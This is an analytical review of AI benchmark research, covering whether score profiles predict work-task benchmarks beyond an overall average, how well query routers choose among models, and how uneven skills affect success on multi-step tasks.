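Zhu used scores that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. They covered 548 configurations, where a configuration is one model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. Zhu kept benchmarks with scores for at least 60 configurations, and configurations with scores on at least eight benchmarks. That left 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work:

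- GDPval, professional tasks on which judges compare two models' work;
- Terminal-Bench v2.1, tasks a model carries out by typing commands to a computer;
- τ²-Bench, customer service conversations in which the model uses software tools;
- τ³-Banking, banking procedures with many steps, governed by a large set of documents.

The other eight benchmarks cover scientific and general knowledge, research-level physics, scientific programming, harder terminal tasks, reasoning over long documents and following instructions. Three of the four work benchmarks had scores for only 112 to 121 configurations. Zhu did not fill in missing scores, so the main analyses use the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

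The prediction test takes each work benchmark in turn as the target. With GDPval as the target, it runs as follows:

1. Remove the GDPval scores from the table and divide the 96 configurations at random into five groups, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside. In the other four, rescale the remaining eleven benchmarks, run a factor analysis on them and calculate each configuration's factor scores.
3. In the same four folds, fit an equation that predicts GDPval from the factor scores, and another that predicts it from the plain average of the eleven benchmarks.
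4. Apply both equations to the configurations in the fold set aside, and record the errors.
5. Repeat with each of the other folds, so that every configuration gets a prediction from equations fitted without it.

Repeating the factor analysis for every fold matters because factor scores depend on weights estimated from data. If Zhu had estimated the weights once from all 96 configurations, each configuration's own scores would have influenced the weights used to predict its results.

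In the hierarchical regressions on schoolchildren, adding a predictor produces a small gain by chance alone. In this procedure, however, an extra predictor can lower accuracy, because the equation also fits chance patterns that do not recur in new cases, so a gain is less likely to be accidental. The procedure estimates how a model would do on a test that many other models have already taken. It cannot predict results on a benchmark nobody has run, because the equations need GDPval scores for the configurations in the other four folds.

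### Three factors against one average

The table gives the average results for the four work benchmarks. The error column is in standard deviations of the benchmark being predicted.

| Predictors | R² on configurations set aside | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| First factor alone | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Three factors | 0.81 | 0.43 |
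| Three factors with model characteristics such as release date | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Predicting with three factors instead of the plain average reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055). Zhu rescaled each benchmark to a variance of 1, so this corresponds to a rise in R² of about 0.037. The error fell by 0.026 for GDPval, 0.028 for Terminal-Bench v2.1, 0.056 for τ³-Banking and 0.038 for τ²-Bench, though the interval for τ²-Bench includes zero.

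The overall index predicts these results much better than IQ predicts school achievement, for which the median R² in the fourth edition of the Woodcock-Johnson was 0.49. Adding the profile raises R² by less here than the median of 0.06 for the children. But relative to the variance still unexplained, the gain is larger for Zhu's models, with a Cohen's f² of 0.19 compared with 0.13 for the children. The effect is modest by either measure. Using the three factors changes a typical model's forecast by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the forecast remains uncertain by more than two-fifths of one.

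The poor result for the first factor is surprising because a first factor normally accounts for most of what benchmarks share. It probably comes from the formula Zhu used to calculate factor scores in the prediction test. The factors correlate strongly, and the formula omits most of what they have in common from the scores. If three factors all correlate at 0.7, the first score calculated this way shares only about 6 per cent of its variance with the average of the three factors. A regression on all three scores can recover the general level, but each score alone mostly reflects a deviation from it. The plain average is therefore a much better stand-in for g, and the gain of 0.037 is measured against it. Measured against the first factor, the gain would have been 0.70, which would be meaningless.

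The gain persisted with numbers of factors other than the three Zhu chose. It was 0.021 with two factors, 0.058 with four and 0.059 with five, all with intervals above zero. Duplicates did not produce the gain either, since it was 0.038 among the 89 models left after keeping only one configuration of each.

Zhu also applied the same test to the eight benchmarks that don't imitate paid work and found an average gain of 0.048, positive on seven of them, but did not calculate intervals. The pattern of scores apparently helps to predict almost any benchmark in this collection, so the results do not show that benchmarks imitating paid work measure something the others don't.

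### The reversal with tree-based methods

Those gains come from ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its weights to reduce overfitting. Zhu also tried elastic net, another linear method, and found almost the same gain, 0.036. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors instead increased the squared error on all four work benchmarks. The increase was 0.23 with a random forest, which roughly doubled the error, and 0.18 with gradient boosting.

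A decision tree splits the data at cut-off values and predicts one number for each resulting group, so it approximates a sloping line with a series of steps. When the average is the only predictor, about 77 configurations are enough for a reasonable approximation. With three factor scores, the tree has to reconstruct the general level from three parts, and it soon has too few configurations in each group to keep splitting. Zhu's factor scoring probably makes this harder because it spreads the general level across all three scores.

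The linear methods are better evidence of how much information the profile contains, because they predicted best whether given the average or the factors. But the reversal shows that the gain is fragile in practice. With fewer than a hundred models, a flexible prediction method may do worse with a detailed profile than with a plain average. Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data, but not which prediction method's results would count.

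### Related benchmarks and related models

When one benchmark is left out, related ones remain in the table. Terminal-Bench v2.1 is closely related to Terminal-Bench Hard, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking belong to the same family. A set of factors can give these related benchmarks more weight than a plain average does. The school regressions have the same problem, because vocabulary tests appear as both predictors and outcomes. Zhu acknowledges that removing all four work benchmarks at once would be a stricter test, but did not run it.

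Reducing the sample to 89 distinct models removes different settings of the same model, but successive models from one company can still fall on both sides of the split. If that company's models are consistently strong at coding for their general level, an equation fitted to some of them can use that pattern to predict the others. This would still help a buyer considering another model from the same company, but the gain might be smaller for a developer whose models were not used to fit the equation.

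Some of the average's accuracy also comes from progress over time. Release date and scale alone explain 46 per cent of the variance in the work benchmarks, and that part does not help a buyer choose between models of the same age and size. If the average and the three factors already capture all the predictive information in date and scale, the average explains about 58 per cent of the remaining variance and the three factors about 65 per cent, a gain of about 7 percentage points. The profile is more useful when the models being compared are more alike, just as it is more useful among pupils of high IQ.

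### Why Zhu found no separate economic factor

Zhu also tested whether the four work benchmarks form a factor of their own. One factor again dominated. The first component explained 79 per cent of the total variance, and in a three-factor solution the first factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the shared variance. Parallel analysis supported one factor.

Zhu then removed the release-date trend from each benchmark, as Krakauer had, and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. This drop of 14.9 points was slightly less than the 15 points specified in advance, and its interval ran from −5 to 33 points, so it remains very uncertain how much of the factor reflects release date. Parallel analysis still supported a single factor. The prediction test used unadjusted scores, but adding release date and other characteristics to the three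 factors did not improve the forecasts.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four work benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But Terminal-Bench Hard also loaded on that factor at 0.82, and a general knowledge test that penalises invented answers loaded at 0.69, so the factor covers more than paid work. The intervals around the loadings are wide.

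The structural test and the prediction test seem to contradict each other, but a simple example shows how both results can occur in the same data. Suppose twelve benchmarks fall into two groups of six. Benchmarks correlate at 0.84 within a group and at 0.75 across groups, so the average correlation is 0.79, the same as in Zhu's data. The first eigenvalue is then

1 + 5 × 0.84 + 6 × 0.75 = 9.7

and the second is

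1 + 5 × 0.84 − 6 × 0.75 = 0.7

Zhu's corresponding eigenvalues were 9.53 and 0.91. In a sample of 96, parallel analysis counts a second factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds 1.57, so it would miss the two groups in the example even though they are real. Predicting one benchmark from the average of the other eleven gives an R² of 0.77, while using separate averages for the two groups gives 0.81. Zhu's gain is therefore about as large as a second dimension would produce if it were too small for parallel analysis to detect.

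It is especially hard for a second factor to pass parallel analysis when the first is dominant. The twelve eigenvalues must add up to 12, and in Zhu's data the first is 9.53. The second would need almost two-thirds of the remaining 2.47 to reach the threshold of 1.57. Finding only one factor under this rule shows that any others are small, but a small factor can still improve a forecast. Researchers should therefore test directly whether a profile improves prediction.

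### Rating questions by what they demand

A benchmark score is an average over easy and hard questions, so it doesn't show which ones a model will get right. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer each question correctly. They wrote rating guides for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, social understanding and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. The language model GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and discussed it until they agreed, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the agreed ratings.

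Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 models and estimated each model's ability on every scale, defined as the level of demand at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. One of Meta's Llama models had an ability of 4.3 on the natural science scale. For each scale, they used only questions on which no other demand was rated higher, to keep other difficulties from distorting the estimate. These abilities do not depend on which other models are in the study, whereas factor scores change whenever researchers add or remove models.

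One of their illustrations shows what a profile could add. A model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25, so comparing averages predicts success. The profile predicts failure, because the question requires 4 on the second scale and the model has 2. This weakest-link rule does not fit the level-and-pattern identity, which assumes that strengths can make up for weaknesses. Under such a rule, unevenness itself lowers performance. A model with an ability of 2.25 on every scale would pass a question with a demand of 2 on every scale, while the uneven model, with the same average, would fail it on the first scale.

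The main predictions come from a separate random forest for each model, trained on the 18 demand ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The table compares them with two methods that use only the text of the question. One represents the question by averaging numerical codes for its words, and the other is a language model trained to predict success. Each figure is the probability that a question the model got right received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

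| Questions left out of training | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The advantage of the demand ratings grows as new questions become less like the old ones, which is when a forecast is most useful. Predictions on new benchmarks were less accurate for models that reason at length before answering, at 0.71 for OpenAI's o1 compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail, and newer models would presumably fail even fewer questions.

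These comparisons do not settle whether a profile predicts results better than an overall score. Most of the demands correlate with one another and with lower success, so a single difficulty rating might predict nearly as well as all 18. Zhou and colleagues report that six well-chosen demands were almost enough. A forecast can also work without information about a model's particular strengths, because some questions are hard for every model. A more direct check would be to predict o1's answers with an equation fitted to GPT-4o and adjusted only for o1's higher general ability. If that equation worked as well as o1's own, o1's particular profile would add nothing to the forecast.

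*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) fits similar profiles to agents interacting in simulated social situations where their interests partly conflict. It estimates each agent's abilities from some of its scores and tests how well they predict the rest. It presents profiles only for agents whose abilities explained at least 35 per cent of the variance in the scores held back. That is a sensible rule for deciding which profiles to trust, but it means the published profiles leave out the agents whose scores were predicted poorly.

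### Models that do better in use than their scores suggest

The stricter test for related models leaves out all of one company's models at once. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, did this for 15 models from eight families. They gave each model seven scores from existing benchmarks, for abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and finding information in long texts. They also rated how well each model carried out seven operations in simulated banking conversations, including planning, choosing actions and recovering from mistakes. For all seven operations, the benchmark scores predicted the left-out family's ratings better than the average of the other families did, though Guo and colleagues describe the prediction as only partial.

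They then predicted how often each model completed its tasks. Operation ratings and benchmark scores together predicted this better than benchmark scores alone. However, the operation ratings and the task results came from the same conversations. A model that chose the wrong action received a low rating for that operation and was also more likely to fail the task, so the improvement is weak evidence that ratings from earlier tests would improve forecasts. They also tested the operation profile alone and the average result of the other families, but not a single average of the seven benchmark scores.

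Two models in their data show a limit of both overall indices and profiles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on all seven benchmark dimensions, averaging 77.9 against 71.0. In the banking conversations, Sonnet 5 scored higher on all seven operations, averaging 68.4 against 53.6. No set of positive weights on the benchmark scores could have put Sonnet 5 ahead. Zhu found something similar on GDPval, where Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among the models furthest below the three-factor forecast. The benchmarks probably lacked a measure of working through many steps with tools, a skill that developers may train to different degrees. If so, the remedy is to add a test of that skill, as researchers on gifted teenagers did when they added a measure of spatial ability to SAT scores.

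### Outcomes outside benchmarks

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, Ho and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues all predicted test scores. None of them compared how well a profile and an overall index predict an outcome from real use, such as an employee's output, a customer's complaints or the number of errors a company had to correct. GDPval comes closest to such an outcome because its tasks copy professional work, but it is still a benchmark that developers know about and can prepare for. Alexander Wan and colleagues (2026) built benchmarks for particular occupations and, by Zhu's account, found that across ten models these matched or beat general benchmarks at predicting GDPval scores in most comparisons.

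Human preferences are another partial exception. *PACE* (2026) cites several analyses in which combined benchmark scores predicted human preference ratings like Chatbot Arena's. These results support using an overall index, but they don't show what the pattern of scores would add. Maimon and colleagues compared the results of 13 models with such ratings, too few to settle the question.

In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) apply the demand scales to workplace tasks. They profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities and asked 410 employees in six occupational areas how important each capability was for their work. A system's suitability for an activity depends on its strength in the capabilities that employees rated most important. Prunty and colleagues checked the method on simulated systems with known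 abilities, but they present the scores as a way to choose which systems to trial, not as a replacement for the trial. Because the scores also set no minimum level for any capability, a system can look suitable overall even if it lacks a capability the work requires.

The findings give reason to expect little from shape in this setting. The systems' scores varied more across capabilities than across model families, and the activities largely needed the same core capabilities. The level-and-pattern identity implies that a profile's shape can change how systems rank from job to job only if the jobs weight capabilities differently and the systems have different shapes. If both differences are small, the system with the highest level will usually come first in every job. But employees' ratings may understate how much jobs differ, since most people would call attention and comprehension important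 in almost any work.

The missing evidence matters because benchmarks share features that real work lacks. Artificial Analysis runs all twelve of Zhu's benchmarks with the same testing software, so a model that works poorly with that software scores lower on all of them. This raises the correlations between benchmarks and makes an average score look more predictive than it would be elsewhere. Results at work also depend on the people who use the model and the software around it. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which predicts success on coding tasks, gives the model and its surrounding software separate ability terms. A company can change its results by changing this software while keeping the same model, and a profile of the model alone would not predict that change.

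Measuring what a profile adds would also take many models. Suppose an overall index explained 40 per cent of the variance in some workplace outcome, and the two extra dimensions of a three-factor profile added 4 percentage points. A study would need about 140 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gain. Zhu needed fewer because the index already explained 77 per cent of the variance, which left less unexplained variance to obscure the effect. A company that tries five models on its own work can see which did best, but it cannot estimate how much weight each part of a profile deserves.

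## Choosing among AI models, and weak points in long tasks

A company that has tried five models on its own work can send programming to one and long documents to another. An overall index might accurately predict every model's average score and still mislead the company if no single model is best at everything. Uneven abilities within one model could also matter, because a long task may fail at whichever step the model does worst.

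### What a router needs

A router is a program that decides which model should answer each query. Most routers learn from records of which models answered past queries correctly. A nearest-neighbour router, one of the simplest kinds, finds the past queries most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them.

Even when models' profiles differ in shape, a router improves accuracy only if the model that is best overall does worse than another model on some queries. Suppose model A answers 90 per cent of mathematics questions and 80 per cent of law questions correctly, while model B answers 70 and 78 per cent. B is relatively better at law, but A is more accurate in both subjects, so the router should send every question to A. This is possible because a model, unlike an army recruit, can fill more than one job at once.

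Routing can also save money, even when the models don't have complementary strengths. If a cheap model answers easy questions as well as an expensive one, the router only has to distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

Researchers compare routers with the best single model and with a perfect chooser, which sees every model's result before it picks. The perfect chooser succeeds whenever at least one model is right, and it usually picks the cheapest correct model. No real router can see the results first, so the perfect chooser's performance is an upper limit for routers.

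### RouterBench

Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024) published *RouterBench*, a set of about 405,000 recorded answers from language models, so that others could test routers, which choose a model for each question, without running the models again. Several of the researchers worked at Martian, which sells routing. A perfect router, which always picked the cheapest model that had answered correctly, was nearly as accurate as possible at low cost. It seldom picked GPT-4, because a cheaper model had usually answered correctly too.

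The trained routers matched the best single models at similar or lower cost, but they did not clearly beat a baseline that ignores the query and mixes models at random in fixed proportions. If a user sends a random half of queries to a model that costs $1 and is right 60 per cent of the time, and the rest to one that costs $10 and is right 80 per cent of the time, the user gets 70 per cent accuracy at an average cost of $5.50. A router has to do better than this to show that it has learned anything about the queries.

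The routers did much better than the random mix on 800 queries from a search company. They learned to send queries containing terms such as "2024" to models with internet access. Here the models differed greatly in what they could do, and the routers could choose between them based on the wording of the query.

Later benchmarks covered more models and routers. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) set up a public leaderboard for routers. Each router chooses from its own set of models, so its rank depends on those models as well as on its choices.

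### Gains from complementary strengths

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten routing methods on the same two sets of models in *LLMRouterBench*. One set contained 20 small models of about the same size, so any gain in accuracy had to come from complementary strengths. The other contained 13 large models from 2025, including GPT-5, that differed widely in price. Each router learned from 70 per cent of the questions and was tested on the rest. The averages in the table give every benchmark equal weight, and the costs are for answering all the test questions.

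| Method of choosing | Accuracy, small models | Accuracy, large models | Cost, large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% | 53.5% | $52 |
| Best single model | 68.0% | 66.0% | $126 |
| Most accurate trained router | 71.9% | 68.6% | $124 |
| Best model for each benchmark | 73.1% | 69.2% | $126 |
| Perfect chooser | 91.6% | 85.7% | $23 |

The fourth row shows what a user could gain from knowing each model's profile of benchmark scores. It is 5.1 percentage points above the best single model for the small models and 3.2 points above for the large ones. The most accurate router, Avengers, recovered about four-fifths of each gain. It sorts queries into 64 groups by similarity and uses the model with the best record in each group.

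GPT-5 was the best large model on seven of the ten benchmarks, so the 3.2-point gain comes from the other three. More than half of it comes from SWE-Bench, where Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 35 per cent of the software problems and GPT-5 fixed 17 per cent. A user who sent software problems to Claude Sonnet 4 and everything else to GPT-5 would get most of the gain without a router.

Two other routers, GraphRouter and RouteLLM, also beat GPT-5, with averages of about 67.7 per cent, but part of their lead seems to come from a scoring discrepancy. In its cheapest setting, GraphRouter cost almost exactly as much as sending every query to Qwen3-235B, an inexpensive model from Alibaba, but it scored 85 per cent on a benchmark of open-ended requests where Qwen3-235B scored 74.

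The commercial router OpenRouter averaged 49.7 per cent on the nine benchmarks it could attempt. GPT-5, one of the models it could choose from, averaged 65.6 per cent on the same nine.

The trained routers' test questions came from the same benchmarks as their training questions, so the routers mostly had to recognise the kind of question. They would probably help less on work unlike the benchmarks.

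### Savings from cheaper models

Avengers has an adjustable trade-off between accuracy and cost. At one setting it slightly exceeded GPT-5's accuracy for $87 instead of $126, a saving of about 30 per cent. At another it scored 60.4 per cent for $14. A random mix of GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B with the same accuracy would cost about $61, so Avengers clearly beat the random-mix baseline that the RouterBench routers had struggled to beat.

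Part of the saving comes from the models' uneven profiles. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, Qwen3-235B answered 54 per cent correctly for $0.20, while GPT-5 answered 48 per cent correctly for $57. Sending such questions to the cheaper model improves accuracy and cuts the cost.

These results support routing more for its savings than for its accuracy. A gain of 2.6 points over GPT-5 may not justify maintaining a router, but a 30 per cent saving would matter to a company with a large bill.

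### Why routers fall far short of the perfect chooser

The perfect chooser beat the best single model by about 20 points or more in both of Li and colleagues' sets. Such gaps seem to show that models have large complementary strengths that a better router could use. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, separate three quantities: the gain of a perfect chooser, the most any router could gain from the information in the query, and the gain a particular router achieves. They tested eight small models on four benchmarks.

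| Benchmark | Best single model | Perfect chooser | Gain of the best router |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 87.3% | 97.0% | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 65.7% | 93.7% | 2.6 points |
| GSM8K | 66.0% | 86.0% | 1.5 points |
| MMLU | 60.7% | 91.3% | 2.3 points |

The best routers achieved only 7.5 to 14.4 per cent of the perfect chooser's gain, which amounts to a few questions on benchmarks of 200 to 300 questions each. After allowing for the number of methods compared, Shihab and colleagues could not rule out a gain of zero on any benchmark.

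Lucky guesses explain part of the gap on multiple-choice tests. If eight models guess independently on a question with four options, at least one is right 90 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). The perfect chooser is credited with that answer, but no real router can predict which model will guess correctly. Guessing can't be the whole explanation, however, because the gap was still 20 points on GSM8K, where the answer is a number and there are no options to choose from.

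Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, checked for another kind of luck by running nine models ten times on each query and taking each model's majority result. The perfect chooser's accuracy fell only from 82.7 to 81.7 per cent, so most of the gap does not come from variation between runs. This check cannot detect a lucky guess that a model repeats on every run.

The main experiment compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the perfect chooser, and the top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. Nearest-neighbour routing was among the leaders on every benchmark. Eight routers gained only 1.24 points of accuracy on average from training on 302,000 queries instead of 23,000, combined with larger text encoders and more thorough training.

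Lu and colleagues also found that the routers sent most queries to the models that were strongest overall. The routers hardly changed their choices on queries that few models could answer, even though the models that answered these correctly were spread more evenly. These queries accounted for 53 to 81 per cent of the gap. The routers were therefore relying mostly on overall level. Lu and colleagues suggest giving a router the beginning of each model's answer, since the query alone may not be enough to predict which model will succeed.

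The models may also differ too little for routing to work well. Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026) found in *When is Routing Meaningful?* that sets of real models were less varied than same-sized sets of models they had designed as specialists. Fewer than ten models captured most of the variety in one large collection. The study also found that nearest-neighbour routers often sent a query to a different model after a rewording that did not change the question.

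Reports on single routers can sound more favourable. *LLMRank* (2025) reports that its router beat GPT-4 on quality and reached 89.2 per cent of the perfect chooser's utility, which combines quality and cost. But a share of the perfect chooser's result is a lenient standard, since GPT-5 alone reached 77 per cent of the perfect chooser's accuracy in Li and colleagues' data.

### When a task needs every skill

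Suppose a task has three steps, each requiring a different skill, and one failed step ruins the task. A model with a 0.8 chance of success at each step completes the task with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. A model with chances of 1, 1 and 0.4 has the same average but completes the task with probability 0.40. If the task needs each skill twice, the probabilities fall to 0.26 for the even model and 0.16 for the uneven one. However many times the task repeats the three skills, the uneven model does as well as an even model with a 0.74 chance at each step.

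Unlike in a linear regression, scatter itself lowers the chance of success here, and it does not matter which of the three skills is weak. Shape matters again when the task needs some skills more often than others:

| How often the task needs each skill | Even model (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | Uneven model (1, 1, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Each once | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Each twice | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| The first two four times, the third once | 0.13 | 0.40 |
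| The first two once, the third three times | 0.33 | 0.06 |

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum. If the task needs skill j a total of n_j times and the chance of success each time is p_j, then

ln(success) = n₁ ln p₁ + n₂ ln p₂ + n₃ ln p₃

The level-and-pattern identity therefore applies to the logarithms of the success rates, weighted by the counts. When the counts are equal, a single number is enough, provided it is the geometric mean rather than the ordinary average. The two models' geometric means, 0.80 and 0.74, put them in the right order. A leaderboard could therefore account for dips, at least in part, without publishing a profile.

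### When steps are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next, and that no one can repair a failure. The table shows how the two models perform when one of these assumptions does not hold and the task needs each skill once.

| Situation | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, no repairs | 0.51 | 0.40 |
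| The model can retry each failed step once | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| A tool raises the third skill to 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| A person does the third step | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| A model that succeeds at a harder step always succeeds at easier ones | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The retry row assumes that the model notices its mistake and that its second attempt is independent of the first. This is reasonable for careless errors. But if a score of 0.4 means that the model fails the same 60 per cent of such problems on every attempt, the uneven model stays at 0.40 even with retries.

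Tools and human help can reverse the ranking, because a calculator or a colleague can cover the uneven model's one weak skill, while the even model still makes errors at the other steps. This works only if the user knows where the weak point is. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model with good average quality can be hard to use productively if users cannot predict how its reliability varies between similar requests. It cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI greatly improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

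The evidence on how much weak points affect long tasks is indirect. Ho and colleagues predicted time horizons well from a single capability number, which would be surprising if weak points often decided the outcome. However, the wide range of models could hide their effect. Claude Sonnet 5's unexpected lead in Guo and colleagues' banking conversations suggests that one skill can matter a lot.

### Defining general AI by a profile

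*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) builds the importance of dips into its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes the abilities to be tested from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, adapts tests designed for people, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100 per cent. The score gives equal weight to ten areas, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory and visual processing.

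In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90 per cent on processing speed and zero on storing long-term memories would still get 9 points towards its total from processing speed, although it could not retain anything it learned. A total of 90 per cent could describe a system that scores 90 in every area or one that scores 100 in nine areas and zero in the tenth, and the second system would fail every task that needs all ten abilities.

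The problem disappears at 100 per cent, because a system can reach that score only by getting full marks in every area. Below that, the score is an ordinary average, so it can show progress towards the goal even when the profile has dips.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition strictly, as requiring a system to match an educated adult across the whole profile. On that reading, the systems that Hendrycks and colleagues evaluated did not qualify because, although strong in knowledge, they had severe deficits elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories. The definition leaves open whether a system qualifies if it shows an ability only when prompted.

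According to Krakauer, "Levels of AGI", a 2023 framework by Meredith Morris and colleagues, separates depth (how well a system performs particular tasks) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can perform), so high scores in a few areas are not enough to make a system general.

### Do dips close as models improve?

Weak points might improve without targeted work as models become more capable overall. The strong general factor in benchmark scores gives some support to this view. The view also fits Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods using more computation have repeatedly outperformed methods built on human knowledge of a particular problem.

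A model's weakest skill can matter less as all its skills improve, even if it remains the weakest. A model with success rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 on three skills has a 0.41 probability of completing a task that uses each skill once. If the rates rise to 0.99, 0.99 and 0.9, the probability rises to 0.88.

Testing whether dips fill in on their own requires following the same weaknesses through successive models. Li and colleagues' tables allow a small comparison of this kind between two versions of one company's model, DeepSeek V3 from March 2025 and the later V3.1-Terminus. The earlier version had a severe dip on the tool-use benchmark τ²-Bench, where the success rate rose from 6 per cent to 45 per cent in the later one. The average on the other nine benchmarks rose by only about 5 points, the SWE-Bench score stayed at 25 per cent, and the SimpleQA score fell from 28 to 25.

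The gap in tool use therefore closed much faster than general progress would explain. DeepSeek said it had trained V3.1 further for tool use and tasks with many steps, so targeted training is the likely cause. A score as low as 6 per cent may also reflect trouble with the format of tool calls, which a developer could fix without improving the model's judgement. One pair of models is not enough to establish a pattern, and companies rarely disclose enough about training to separate the effects of targeted training from general progress.

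Long-term memory was still a weak point in 2025, despite general progress. Reynolds noted that year that many models could not retain new information between sessions. Developers worked around this by giving models very long inputs or letting them search stored text. Such workarounds can be enough for many tasks, as the tool example shows, without improving the underlying ability.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect dips to persist. Shu treats training as a limited budget of changes to the model, spread unevenly over its abilities. If training keeps favouring the same abilities, gains will remain uneven unless improving one ability also improves others. Shu predicts that making a model larger may not remove its dips if the training objective stays narrow, and that adding an objective for a neglected ability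 can revive that ability. These predictions come from a mathematical model, not from measurements of commercial systems.

Further training can even weaken an ability. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) examines a small network on a task where the right prediction depends on both the state of a board and how the board reached that state. The task is small enough to check whether the network has learned an intermediate quantity the task requires. The network could represent this quantity without using it reliably in its predictions, and it could lose the quantity under further training. Some failures remained even when the network had the exact quantity available. Large language models may behave differently.
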